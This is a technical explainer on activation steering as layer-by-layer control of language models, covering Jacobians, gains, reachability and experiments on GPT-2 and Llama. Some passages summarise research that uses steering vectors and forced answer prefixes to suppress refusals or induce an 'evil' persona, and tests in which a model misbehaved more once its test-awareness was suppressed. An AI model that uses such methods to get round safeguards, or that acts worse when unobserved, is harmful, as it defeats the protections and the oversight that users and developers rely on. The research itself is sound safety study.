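# Activation steering as a control problem across a network's layers

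## Steering vectors, layers as time steps, and the control terms needed

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, while leaving its trained weights unchanged. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares steering with the two usual ways of adapting a model: fine-tuning, which changes the weights, and prompting, which changes the input. Researchers have used steering to make models less toxic or more truthful, and also to stop them refusing harmful requests.

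The simplest form of activation steering adds one fixed vector at one layer of the network. Since 2023, and mostly in 2025 and 2026, several researchers have treated the layers as the time steps of a controlled system and the added vectors as its control inputs. Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with such systems, has exact results on what inputs can achieve and how much control effort that takes. It is unclear how much of this applies to language models, or whether steering at many layers works better than steering at one.

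### The residual stream and the steering vector

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and the updates from all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream.

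Each layer makes two additions. Attention brings in information from the residual streams of earlier tokens. A small neural network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each token's vector separately. For one token with vector xₖ on entry to layer k:

m = xₖ + Attentionₖ(normalised xₖ, with the earlier tokens)

xₖ₊₁ = m + MLPₖ(normalised m)

Normalising means rescaling the vector to a standard size. After the last layer, a matrix turns the last token's vector into a score for every possible next token.

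Because layers only add to the residual stream, anything put into it stays there until a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this by adding the negative of what is already there. An added vector of a given size also has less effect when the stream's own vector is long, because of normalisation.

Steering needs a direction in this space that corresponds to a behaviour. The usual recipe is a difference in means. Collect one set of prompts that show the behaviour and another that show its opposite, run the model on both, record the residual vectors at layer k, and subtract the averages:

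vₖ = (mean of xₖ over the first set) − (mean of xₖ over the second set)

Anything the two sets share cancels out. The method relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network encodes concepts as directions. Ostermann and colleagues point out that the hypothesis need not hold for every concept or layer, because steering only requires places where adding a vector has a predictable effect.

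The method took its present form in 2023. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) describes Activation Addition, which uses a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The researchers subtracted one prompt's activations from the other's at one layer, multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added it to the stream of a new prompt, after which "I hate you because" continued as a declaration of love. In GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers, adding a vector for weddings already had an effect at the first layer. The effect peaked at layer 6, where over 90% of completions touched on weddings, against about 2% without steering, and declined at later layers. Later that year, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) replaced the single pair with hundreds of multiple-choice questions,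 each used twice with a different answer letter at the end. The averaged vector was added at every token after the prompt. The group tried all 32 layers of the chat version of Llama 2 7B and found that layer 13 and its neighbours were the most effective, and that large multipliers spoiled the text. Both groups chose one layer by trying them all, and the best depth differed considerably between the two models.

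### Depth as time

To treat this as a control problem one has to say what the state of the system is. Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, take depth as time and the last token's residual vector as the state, since the model predicts the next token from that vector. They hold the rest of the prompt fixed, which makes it part of the rule that each layer applies. With steering, the rule is

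xₖ₊₁ = fₖ(xₖ + aₖvₖ)

Here fₖ is everything layer k does to the last token given this prompt, vₖ is the steering vector, and aₖ is how much of it to add. The sequence x₁, x₂, x₃, … is the layer trajectory. In single-layer steering, only one aₖ is nonzero. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, add the vector after the layer instead. This only shifts the index, since adding a vector after layer 5 is the same as adding it before layer 6.

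The functions fₖ are nonlinear and nobody can solve such a system by hand. For small pushes there is a standard way around this. Run the model once without steering and keep its trajectory. Let δxₖ be the difference that steering makes to the state at layer k. Then

δxₖ₊₁ ≈ Aₖ(δxₖ + aₖvₖ)

where Aₖ is the Jacobian of layer k, the matrix that says how a small change in each entry of the layer's input changes each entry of its output. Since a layer adds to the stream, Aₖ is the identity matrix plus the derivative of the layer's own contribution. A push passes straight through, and the layer's reaction to it comes on top.

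A toy network with four layers shows how this works. Its state is two numbers, (p, q), and the steering vector is (1, 0) at every layer. The concept score, which measures the behaviour we care about, is the first number of the final output.

| Layer | What the layer turns a small change (p, q) into | Change in the output after a push of 1 on entry to this layer | Change in the concept score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
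| 1 | (0.5p, q) | (0.55, 0.25) | 0.55 |
| 2 | (p, 0.5p + q) | (1.1, 0.5) | 1.1 |
| 3 | (p + 0.4q, q) | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| 4 | (0.5p + q, q) | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 |

A push of 2 on entry to layer 2 changes the activation by (2, 0). Layer 2 turns this change into (2, 1), layer 3 into (2.4, 1) and layer 4 into (2.2, 1), so the concept score rises by 2.2. The product of the Jacobians, A₄A₃A₂, gives the final effect of any push on entry to layer 2. Its rows are (1.1, 1.2) and (0.5, 1), and its first column, (1.1, 0.5), is the effect of one unit along (1, 0).

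The score moves by 1.1 per unit of push at layer 2, and this number is the gain of that layer. In a network of n layers, with c for the direction that the concept score measures,

gₖ = c · (Aₙ … Aₖ₊₁Aₖvₖ)

The gain depends on every layer the push passes through. Layer 4 of the toy network halves the first coordinate, so a push at layer 3 or 4 loses half its effect. A push at layer 2 has a larger effect only because layer 2 copies part of it into the second coordinate and layer 4 adds that copy back.

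Nettasinghe and Joseph tested the linear version on GPT-2-large by compressing its Jacobians to 32 dimensions and comparing the gains these predicted with the gains they measured. The rank correlation was 0.99 or 1.00 on every task they plotted. This is strong evidence that the compression works but weaker evidence of linearity, because the measured gains also came from small pushes, and for very small pushes the chain rule guarantees that the product of the full Jacobians is right. Agreement did stay high over a broad range of push sizes, which gives linearity some further support. Still, the error of a linear approximation typically grows with the square of the deviation, so doubling a push can quadruple the error, and practical steering often uses large pushes.

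The Jacobians also change from prompt to prompt. Skifstad and colleagues compared the dominant directions of 50 Jacobians at each layer of Google's open model Gemma-2-2B, scoring their similarity from 0 to 1. For unrelated prompts, the similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers. In the middle layers it was only around 0.5, even for prompts about the same concept. A gain measured on one prompt may therefore be wrong for the next, especially in the middle layers, where Panickssery and colleagues got their best results. According to *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026), the effect of a fixed steering vector likewise depends on the hidden state it is added to and on the computation that follows.

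### Control terms

An actuator is a place and direction through which a controller can push the system, such as a car's throttle. In steering, layer 13 of Llama 2 with its sycophancy vector is one actuator, and layer 14 with its own vector is another. (Sycophancy is the habit of telling users what they want to hear.) Engineers also use "gain" for the multipliers inside a controller. Here, "controller gain" refers to those multipliers, to distinguish them from the gain of a layer.

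Intervention energy is the sum, over layers, of the squared size of what the controller adds. In the toy network, a push of 1 at layer 2 and another of 1 at layer 4 use 2 units of energy and raise the concept score by 1.1 + 0.5 = 1.6. Using the same energy at layer 2 alone allows a push of about 1.41, which raises the score by 1.56. Spreading the energy equally over both layers is therefore slightly better, and splitting the pushes in proportion to the gains would be better still. If we instead add up the sizes of the pushes without squaring them, a single push of 2 at layer 2 has the same total as the two separate pushes but raises the score by 2.2. Squaring penalizes large pushes more heavily, so it favours many small ones. Whether multi-layer steering needs less intervention than single-layer steering therefore depends on how intervention is measured.

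The reachable set contains everything that the allowed inputs can produce from a given starting point. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) defines it this way for generative models. In the toy network, pushes at layer 2 alone can move the output only along the direction (1.1, 0.5). Pushes at layer 4 move it only along (0.5, 0), and adding layer 3 doesn't help because its pushes move the output along the same line. Pushes at layers 2 and 4 together can move the output to any point in the plane, as long as the linear approximation holds and the pushes can be any size.

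More actuators, then, enlarge the reachable set only if the network turns their pushes in different directions (the exact test is the rank of a matrix). Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese's *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control* gives an even simpler example of a system where extra steps don't help. It has two numbers that change only when an input is added, and each step adds the same input to both. If they start equal, no sequence of inputs will separate them.

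The target also matters. If only the concept score counts, steering layer 2 of the toy network can produce any score by itself, and steering a second layer can reduce the effort required but can't make any new score reachable. The reachable states also depend on whether the input is a steering vector or a prompt. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that steering almost surely takes a model into internal states that no prompt could produce.

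Controllability is stronger than reachability because it requires every target in some set to be reachable from every starting point considered. For example, any desired level of formality is reachable on one prompt if a steering vector can produce it there, and the model is controllable for formality if the vector can do so on all the prompts the model is likely to receive. Cheng and colleagues use this definition. Dahleh and colleagues define controllability more narrowly, as the ability to bring any state to zero. For linear systems like theirs, the two definitions are equivalent when the system's matrix is invertible.

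A setpoint is the value a controller is meant to reach and hold. *Introduction to Control* (Bernhardsson, 2020) uses the example of a car's cruise control, where the setpoint is the speed the driver wants. An open-loop controller carries out a plan made in advance, such as holding the throttle at one angle, so the car slows down on a hill. A closed-loop controller measures the speed and corrects any difference from the setpoint.

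Contrastive Activation Addition is open-loop because it adds the same vector whatever the current activation is. A closed-loop version would measure how far the state already lies along vₖ and add only what is needed to reach a target value, the setpoint. With a setpoint of 5, it adds 2 units when the measured value is 3 and nothing when the value is already 5. Skifstad and colleagues prove that this correction is the smallest change that puts the state exactly on the setpoint at that layer, but this result does not cover what later layers do to the state. Feedback can also make a system unstable and carry sensor noise into its behaviour, according to the *Introduction* on FBSwiki, the companion site to a control textbook.

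### What the picture leaves out, and the two clocks

The state equation tracks one token's activations and treats the other tokens' activations as fixed. This assumption holds when steering changes only the last token in a single forward pass, because each token in these models attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the change can't affect the tokens before it. When steering changes many tokens, as in Contrastive Activation Addition, attention also carries the changes from earlier tokens into the current one, and the matrices Aₖ don't include this effect.

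The equation also covers only one pass through the network. To write a sentence, a model produces a token, appends it to the input and runs again, so changing one token changes the input to every later pass. Skifstad and colleagues leave this loop out when they plan their interventions, and apply the same controller again at each new token.

A time step can be a layer or a token. With layers as steps, the process runs within one forward pass, and both the number of steps and the size of the state are fixed. Each token step takes a full pass, and the state is the text so far, which keeps growing. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), an early control theory of prompting, uses token steps, as does the survey *When control meets large language models* (2026). Cheng and colleagues use a longer step, a whole turn of dialogue. In *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues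 (2025) model what happens from layer to layer, which they say distinguishes their work from earlier control-theoretic studies.

Steering can be controlled across both layers and tokens. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) addresses which tokens to steer at and describes control across layers as a complement, with token selection determining when to steer and layer control determining how strongly. Control across a network's layers mainly treats the layers as time steps, but tokens also matter as time steps when the effects of steering fade or build up over a text.

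### One layer or many

Practice has not settled on whether to steer at one layer or at every layer. *Depth-Aware Activation Steering via Attention Residuals* (2026) describes injection at one layer as the typical method and criticizes it for ignoring how the intervention should propagate through the remaining layers. Skifstad and colleagues steer at every layer, citing recent results that this is most effective.

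Whether they are right depends partly on what "better" means. It can mean a larger effect, the same effect with less energy or less damage to the text, or fewer failures. Adding a second push of the same size to the first will often give a larger effect, but it uses more energy and may make the text worse. Failures are easy to miss in averages. When Panickssery and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.56, but adding it also lowered the probability slightly, to 0.60. There were only 50 test questions, so the small drop may be noise, but adding the vector clearly did not have the intended effect.

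Steering failures are also partly predictable. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) describes a classifier that uses the model's hidden states in the first steps of generation to predict whether a steering attempt will work. On concepts it had not seen before, it scored about 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Comparisons between steering at many layers and steering at one must therefore hold the cost equal, since a larger effect otherwise means little, and count the prompts on which each method fails.

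## What steering at one layer or many can reach

In the toy network, pushes at layers 2 and 4 could together move the output to any point in a plane. A real model has thousands of numbers in its state but only a few dozen layers, so by the same calculation, pushes at every layer could together reach only a small part of its possible states.

### Counting dimensions

Take the linear rule for small pushes, δxₖ₊₁ ≈ Aₖ(δxₖ + aₖvₖ), and follow the pushes to the end. Layer 1 turns its push a₁v₁ into a₁A₁v₁. Layer 2 receives that, adds its own push, and turns the sum into a₁A₂A₁v₁ + a₂A₂v₂. After all n layers:

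δxₙ₊₁ ≈ a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ, where wₖ = Aₙ … Aₖ₊₁Aₖvₖ

The vector wₖ is the shift in the last layer's output produced by one unit of layer k's steering vector. If the steering vectors are fixed, so are the wₖ, and the controller can only choose how much of each to add. The combinations of n such vectors form a space of at most n dimensions, and the exact number is the rank of the matrix with w₁ to wₙ as its columns. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers and a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, so steering every layer with one fixed vector per layer can reach at most 32 dimensions of final shifts and misses at least 4,064.

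The rank can also be lower than the number of layers, as in the toy network, where steering all four layers gives a rank of only two.

This is a version of a standard test in control theory. A linear system with constant matrices is completely controllable exactly when its controllability matrix, which is built like the one above, has full rank. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) applies this test to Mamba, an architecture that carries a fixed-size state from token to token. Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, multiplies layer Jacobians in the same way for a network with one input and four hidden neurons. Near an input of 0.5, the neurons move by 0.740, −0.238, 0.464 and 0.073 per unit of change in the input. Because there is only one input, the four neurons can only move together along one line. Moon grades the neurons by the squares of these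 numbers, and by that measure the first is about a hundred times easier to move than the last. The rank test does not measure such differences, so a direction counts as reachable however weakly the pushes act on it.

The limit of 32 doesn't depend on the linear approximation. With large pushes, the reachable states lie on a curved surface instead of a flat one, but 32 adjustable numbers still can't smoothly fill a 4,096-dimensional space. Feedback matters only when the starting point varies. From a fixed starting point, an open-loop controller could add the same amounts at the 32 layers as a closed-loop controller, so feedback doesn't extend what steering can reach.

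Many methods have even less freedom because they use a single strength setting for all layers. The small final shifts they can produce therefore lie on a line, as with single-layer steering.

If the controller can choose the whole vector u at a single layer, the final shift is Aₙ … Aₖu. When that product of Jacobians is invertible, the controller can produce any small final shift, and applying the inverse to the desired shift gives the push required. In the toy network, the fixed vector (1, 0) at layer 2 could never shift the output by (0, 1), but the push (−2.4, 2.2) at the same layer does so exactly. This push is more than three times as long as the shift it produces, so a reachable target may still require a large push.

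| What the controller may choose | Free numbers | Dimensions of the final shift it can reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strength of one fixed vector at one layer | 1 | 1 |
| One shared strength for fixed vectors at 32 layers | 1 | 1 |
| A separate strength for one fixed vector at each of 32 layers | 32 | at most 32 |
| Any vector at one layer | 4,096 | 4,096, if the later Jacobians are invertible |
| Any vector at each of 32 layers | 131,072 | 4,096 |

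The controller of Skifstad and colleagues belongs in the last row because their state equation allows any vector at every layer. Steering at 31 of those 32 layers is redundant for reaching a given final state.

Invertibility is a mild condition, because each layer's Jacobian is the identity plus another matrix, and such a sum lacks an inverse only in special cases. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) also covers large shifts. It studies functions of the form x + f(normalised x), which is how current transformers wrap their attention and MLP steps, and proves that they are surjective for any continuous f, meaning that every possible output has at least one input that produces it. Normalisation keeps the input of f within bounds, so f can only add a correction of limited size. To reach a target y, x must equal y minus the correction at x, and Brouwer's fixed-point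 theorem guarantees that such an x exists. The guarantee depends on the residual connection, since softmax attention alone and two-layer MLPs alone are not almost always surjective.

With the earlier tokens held fixed, both halves of a layer have this form for the last token, so a freely chosen vector at any single layer can in principle put the last token's final state anywhere. Jiang and Haghtalab point out that such an input may exist but be impossible to find efficiently.

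So reachability alone gives no reason to prefer many layers unless the directions are fixed, and even then only the number of independent directions matters. Thirty-two independent vectors at one layer also give 32 dimensions, and they stay independent if the later Jacobians are invertible. Vectors spread over four layers can collapse onto each other, as they did in the toy network. Controlling a single concept score takes only one direction, while setting five scores independently takes at least five, at one layer or several.

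### What a later push cannot change

The count above concerns only the final state. A push at layer 20 doesn't change what layers 1 to 19 computed for that token, and later tokens can still use those results, because attention at each layer uses the earlier tokens' residual streams at that same depth. If a push at layer 5 and a different push at layer 20 lead to the same final state, each possible next token gets the same score in both runs. But the residual streams still differ from layer 5 to layer 19, so the texts can diverge once the next token attends to them.

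With a free vector at one layer, a controller can choose the state at one depth, which then determines the states at all later depths. To choose the state at every depth, it must add a vector at every depth. Steering at many layers therefore has an advantage when a concept must stay at a setpoint throughout the network. A controller steering at one layer can bring the concept to the setpoint at the end, but it generally can't hold it there all the way through.

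### Steered states and prompted states

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, by Aayush Mishra, Daniel Khashabi and Anqi Liu, proves that steering almost surely leads to states that no prompt produces. This doesn't contradict Jiang and Haghtalab's result that the last token's state can be put anywhere, because their inputs are arbitrary vectors rather than prompts. A prompt is a finite string from a finite vocabulary, so all prompts can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and their internal states form a list of separate points in a continuous space. Steering moves one of these points, and the chance that it lands exactly on another is zero.

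Proving this for actual steering vectors takes more work, because a difference in means comes from the same model it is added to and might equal the difference between two natural states. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu treat the squared distance between one prompt's steered state and another prompt's natural state as a function of the model's weights. With smooth activation functions such as GELU, this function is real-analytic, meaning it equals its own Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. So it is enough to find one setting of the weights at which the two states differ, and they construct one for each way in which two prompts can differ. They also show that if a vector is designed to force a match at one token, the states almost surely differ at the next.

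The theorem assumes random initial weights and a finite number of gradient steps in training. "Almost surely" refers to the random draw of those weights. Each contrast set needs at least two prompts, the prompts can't all have the same length, and no position can have the same token in every prompt of a set. The researchers consider this last assumption realistic, but taken literally, it fails for most chat models, whose prompts all begin with the same start-of-text token. This is probably harmless, since subtracting the averages tends to cancel tokens that both sets share.

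The experiments used the chat versions of three small models (Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B), one vector that suppresses refusals and one that induces an "evil" persona, with ten test prompts for each. The SipIt algorithm tried to reconstruct each prompt from its activations by testing every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeping the match, and moving on to the next position. It recovered the prompts from natural activations but failed at the first token every time on steered ones. This result is weaker than it sounds because the state at the first position depends only on the first token, so SipIt compared only about as many candidates as there are tokens in the vocabulary.

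In a second experiment, the researchers allowed longer prompts, with up to 64 examples of harmful requests and compliant answers before the test request. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama often complied, but its activations had moved further from the steered ones.

The theorem has two gaps, both acknowledged in the paper. It doesn't cover quantization, the rounding of activations to a limited number of bits, and it doesn't rule out a prompt coming very close to a steered state. An experiment with a version of Llama rounded to four bits gave similar results, but the proof doesn't extend to such models. If a model has 2,048 numbers in its residual stream, with 16 bits for each, the stream can take 2³²⁷⁶⁸ different values. With a vocabulary of 2¹⁷ (about 131,000) tokens, there are more prompts of 1,928 tokens than that, so some of them must share a state. The theorem's argument, which relies on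 prompts producing separate points in a continuous space, then no longer applies. Prompts may still be unable to reach steered states, but showing this would take a different proof.

The question of near-matches matters more for interpreting steering experiments. The theorem holds for a push of any size, even one too small to change a word of the output. Some prompt could therefore still produce the steered behaviour even though no prompt produces the exact steered state. The researchers go beyond their theorem when they write that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt".

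They draw a more careful conclusion about safety testing, and it holds up. Steering a model into misbehaving doesn't show that a user could do the same by typing prompts. They cite Anthropic's tests of Claude 4.5, which found almost no unsafe responses under standard conditions but more when researchers steered the model to suppress its awareness of being tested. In one trial, the misalignment rate was 8%. Such a result could mean that the model behaves worse when it believes nobody is testing it, or that the vector pushed it into a state that never arises in use. Neither the steering experiment nor the theorem can settle which explanation is right. To find out, one has to look for realistic prompts that have the same effect.

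### Which outputs prompts can reach

Cheng and colleagues measure reachability from a model's outputs, without using its internal states. They sample inputs, run the model, and score a property of each output, such as its formality from 0 to 1. They divide the range of scores into N bins and count a bin as reachable if an output's score falls into it.

How many samples does this take? Suppose each bin that matters comes up with probability at least p on every try. The chance that m independent tries all miss a given bin is at most (1 − p)ᵐ, so the chance of missing at least one of N bins is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. Keeping this below a tolerated error δ, and remembering that N bins take at least N samples to fill, gives

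m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

With 10 bins and both δ and p at 0.05, log(0.005)/log(0.95) ≈ 103.3, so 104 samples are enough. In a check with Google's Gemma3-4B, about 40 samples would have been enough.

The bound requires no knowledge of the model, but it depends on p. A score that the sampled inputs produce less than one time in twenty may not show up, and the method treats it as negligible. "Unreachable" therefore means that requests of the kind the experimenter chose rarely produce that score, though some input still might.

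To estimate controllability, the group repeats this from many starting prompts and keeps the bins reached in every sample of outputs. They want bins that are reachable from at least 90% of starting prompts. With error settings of 0.05, this requires at least 57 starting prompts. Each reachable set must be estimated with much more than 95% confidence, because 57 independent estimates at 95% would all be right only about one time in twenty.

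In the main experiment, the group asked three small models to write a text of a given formality and, after each attempt, told them the requested score and the actual one. Without examples in the prompt, none was fully controllable within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B were, but SmolLM3-3B was not. The models often overshot despite the feedback.

Success on one task didn't predict success on another. Gemma3-4B could reach 80% of the requested string lengths from 1 to 10 characters and 61% of the requested average word lengths, while Qwen3-4B reached only 7% of the word lengths. But Qwen3-4B was fully controllable when asked for an odd or even number, and Gemma3-4B was not. Within the Qwen family, coverage of the formality range grew steadily with model size, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. These are small models from 2025, so their failures are weak evidence about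 the much larger models in use now.

Image generators gave the clearest evidence that a model can be able to produce a value without reliably producing it on request. Two of them, FLUX-s and SDXL, produced the full range of colour saturation over many requests, but the correlation between requested and delivered saturation was below 0.1.

Cheng and colleagues say their framework fits any intervention, including steering, but all their experiments use prompts. Steering comes up only in the theory in the appendix, where one lemma shows that a model with a vocabulary of V tokens can produce at most Vᵗ different texts in t tokens, however many interventions are available. The experiments are good evidence that prompting small models is an unreliable form of control, but they provide no evidence about steering, whether at one layer or many.

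Two papers from 2023 made more confident claims. In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) argued that a well-trained chatbot is controllable, meaning that a user with enough time can steer it to any meaningful state with near certainty. "Meaningful" covers anything one can put together from pieces of internet text, and "well-trained" means, roughly, that the model produces such text and not gibberish. They assumed that among meanings, the map from one state of the conversation to the next is effectively invertible, and they did not test controllability experimentally.

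Their theorems are conditional. One shows that a user can control the last few tokens of the conversation if, with the rest of the context fixed, varying a single token yields every possible next output exactly once. Probably no real model meets this condition, because in most contexts swapping one word leaves many of the likely continuations unchanged. The theorem may therefore not apply to actual chatbots, even if it is correct.

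Aman Bhargava, Cameron Witkowski and colleagues argue in *What's the Magic Word?* that the restriction to meaningful text makes these results hard to use, because it excludes strange inputs, which are often the ones that work. They instead used an optimization algorithm to search for up to ten tokens that, when placed before a piece of Wikipedia text, would make a target token the model's most likely next token. They tested Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. The token that actually came next in Wikipedia was reachable in at least 97% of 5,000 cases, and the 75 tokens that the model ranked highest were reachable at least 85% of the time. For targets drawn from the whole vocabulary, the figure for Falcon-7b was 46%. These numbers are lower bounds, because a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt exists.

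They also prove a limit in the other direction for a single attention step. The step's output is a weighted average over tokens, some of which the user can't change. If the fixed tokens' contribution points too far from the target, the user's k tokens can't cancel it. The most they can cancel is proportional to k and also depends on how large their vectors can be. The theorem leaves out the residual connection and the MLP, so it doesn't apply to a whole transformer.

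These findings conflict less than they seem to. Bhargava and colleagues searched separately for each target word and accepted any string of tokens that produced it, however odd, while Cheng and colleagues sampled polite requests and scored whole texts. A model can produce almost every next word when given the right rare string and still fail to write at 60% formality when asked.

### From a state to a behaviour

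A language model turns a continuous state into one of a finite number of tokens, so a whole region of states leads to the same next token, and steering only has to move the state into the right region. For example, let the final state be two numbers (x, y), and let three tokens A, B and C have the scores x, −x and y, with the model picking the highest. From the state (1, −0.5), pushes along x can switch the choice between A and B but never produce C, because C stays at −0.5 and either A or B always scores at least 0. A push of 2 along y produces C. One vector at one layer is usually enough to make "yes" beat "no". When the target is a particular word out of 100,000, the line along which a single vector moves the state may never cross the right region, and additional independent directions help.

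Behaviours such as refusing or flattering are defined even more loosely, since very many texts count as examples. In one test, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu showed Llama-3.2-1B a harmful answer it had given under steering and told it to copy the text. The model copied it word for word, but its activations still didn't match the steered ones.

They also tried to break refusals by forcing the model's answer to begin with the word "Here". On 572 harmful requests, this raised the share of answers without a typical refusal phrase from 4% to 93% for Llama-3-8B, close to the 99% that steering achieved. This measure overstates how well forcing the first word works, because an answer that starts with "Here" is less likely to contain "I can't", even if it is useless. But on a version of the same model trained to withstand harmful changes to its activations, forcing the first word never worked, while steering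 still worked 91% of the time. It is unknown whether another prompt would have worked.

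## The cheapest way to spread an intervention across layers in GPT-2

Raising a single concept score takes only one direction, so in principle any layer with a nonzero gain can do it alone, though some layers need a larger push than others. Nettasinghe and Joseph worked out which schedule of pushes across layers uses the least intervention energy and tested it on GPT-2-large, a 2019 model with 36 layers and 1,280 numbers in its residual stream. This schedule pushes at every layer in proportion to that layer's gain. It matched or beat every schedule they compared it with, but their main comparisons did not include the best single layer, and the ranking can change if interventions are measured by something other than energy.

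### Fitting a linear model to each layer

Nettasinghe and Joseph used ten tasks with two classes each, including positive and negative film reviews, toxic comments and ironic tweets. They split the prompts for each task into three separate sets. They used the first to compute the steering vectors, which are differences in means scaled to length 1, the second to model the network, and the third for testing.

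Only the last token's vector changes, while the other tokens' vectors stay fixed. Nettasinghe and Joseph call this a frozen-context map. The attention step's output can still change, because the last token's vector determines how strongly it attends to each earlier token.

Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, instead treat the output of attention as an outside input. They checked this assumption on GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B. A token's state explained only 8% to 22% of the variation in what attention added to it, but in the most closely related directions the correlation was between 0.82 and 0.96. Pushing the state along one of these directions could change the attention output considerably, so it is safer to include that change in the layer's map when predicting gains.

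The Jacobian of one GPT-2-large layer has about 1.6 million entries. Nettasinghe and Joseph never compute it in full, because they only need its product with a few chosen vectors. For a vector w, finite differences give

Aₖw ≈ [fₖ(xₖ + εw) − fₖ(xₖ − εw)] / 2ε

with a step ε of 0.002. They use this as a fallback when automatic differentiation, which needs no step size, is unavailable.

A Krylov basis supplies the 32 directions kept at each layer when the system is compressed to 32 dimensions. In a system with the same matrix A at every step, a push along b becomes Ab after one step and A²b after two. A Krylov subspace is spanned by the first few of these vectors. These vectors are also the columns of the controllability matrix, in the form given in *Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026), a survey of control with few inputs. A Krylov basis therefore keeps the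 directions in which pushes can move the system and drops the others.

GPT-2 has a different Jacobian at each layer, so products of Jacobians replace the powers of A. The first of the 32 directions at each layer is the steering vector. For the other 31, Nettasinghe and Joseph take the steering vectors as they emerge from their layers, average them over 128 prompts and carry them forward through averaged Jacobians. They then remove the component along the next steering vector and turn the remainder into perpendicular vectors of length 1.

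In the toy network, a push of (1, 0) at the input to layer 2 comes out as (1, 0.5). Removing the part along the steering vector leaves (0, 0.5), so the second basis direction is (0, 1). If the state had a thousand more numbers that these pushes never affected, the basis would leave them out.

Principal components, the directions in which activations vary most, would be a more common choice. Dhor and Chen compared them with directions from their own linear depth model by using each to predict a later layer's state in GPT-2 small. On a scale from 0 for the best possible predictor to 1 for random directions, principal components scored 0.48 better one layer ahead but only 0.12 better nine layers ahead. This shrinking advantage is a reason to doubt principal components across many layers, but they never did worse, so the result doesn't prove that a Krylov basis is better.

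Let Pₖ be the matrix with the 32 basis directions at layer k as its columns. The reduced deviation rₖ = Pₖᵀδxₖ then follows

rₖ₊₁ ≈ Āₖrₖ + aₖb̄ₖ, where Āₖ = Pₖ₊₁ᵀAₖPₖ and b̄ₖ = Pₖ₊₁ᵀAₖvₖ

Each Āₖ is only 32 × 32. Nettasinghe and Joseph call this a linear layer-variant (LLV) surrogate because every layer has its own matrix. Dhor and Chen found that fitting a separate matrix for each layer, rather than one for all layers, reduced prediction error by 39% in GPT-2 small, 22% in Gemma-2-2B and 16% in Qwen3-8B.

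### Predicted and measured gains

The predicted gain of layer k is the change in the concept score after b̄ₖ is multiplied by the remaining reduced matrices. The gains for all layers form a curve that shows how sensitive the score is to a push at each depth. Nettasinghe and Joseph calculate this curve for each prompt and then average the curves. Averaging the layers across prompts first can give a different result. Suppose two layers each double a push on one prompt and each erase it on another. The gains are 4 and 0, which average to 2, but multiplying the averaged layers would give 1 × 1 = 1.

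The researchers measured the real gains on test-set prompts by adding the steering vector to the last token at one layer, with a strength of 0.1 and then −0.1, and dividing the difference between the two scores by 0.2. Averaged over tasks, the rank correlation between predicted and measured curves was about 0.77 for GPT-2, 0.81 for GPT-2-medium and 0.995 for GPT-2-large. They conclude that a small linear model predicts depth dynamics better as language models grow.

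That conclusion rests on three models, and most of the improvement comes between the last two. The rank correlation also depends on the number of layers. If the predicted order were right except that every neighbouring pair of ranks was swapped (first with second, third with fourth and so on), the correlation would be 0.958 for the 12 layers of GPT-2 but 0.995 for the 36 layers of GPT-2-large. The number of layers could therefore explain a small part of the trend, but far from all of the rise from 0.77.

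Thirty-two dimensions are also unlikely to be too few for the smallest model. With one fixed steering vector per layer, the pushes in a 12-layer model can excite at most 12 directions on any one prompt, so a 12-dimensional basis made for that prompt could reproduce all its linear gains exactly. The surrogate's errors on GPT-2 must have another source, most likely that all prompts share one basis, or that the test prompts have different gains from the prompts used for fitting. If so, the surrogate may fit GPT-2-large better because that model's prompts have more in common, not because its dynamics on a single prompt are simpler.

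Evidence from other model families is mixed. At middle depth, the error of Dhor and Chen's linear model fell steadily with size, from 0.30 in GPT-2 small to 0.18 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.15 in Qwen3-8B. But in their comparison of separate and pooled fits, the errors of the separate fits did not fall steadily (0.26, 0.33 and 0.24). Both sets of errors are for predictions one layer ahead, which is easier than predicting a gain across the whole network. The three models also differ in many ways other than size.

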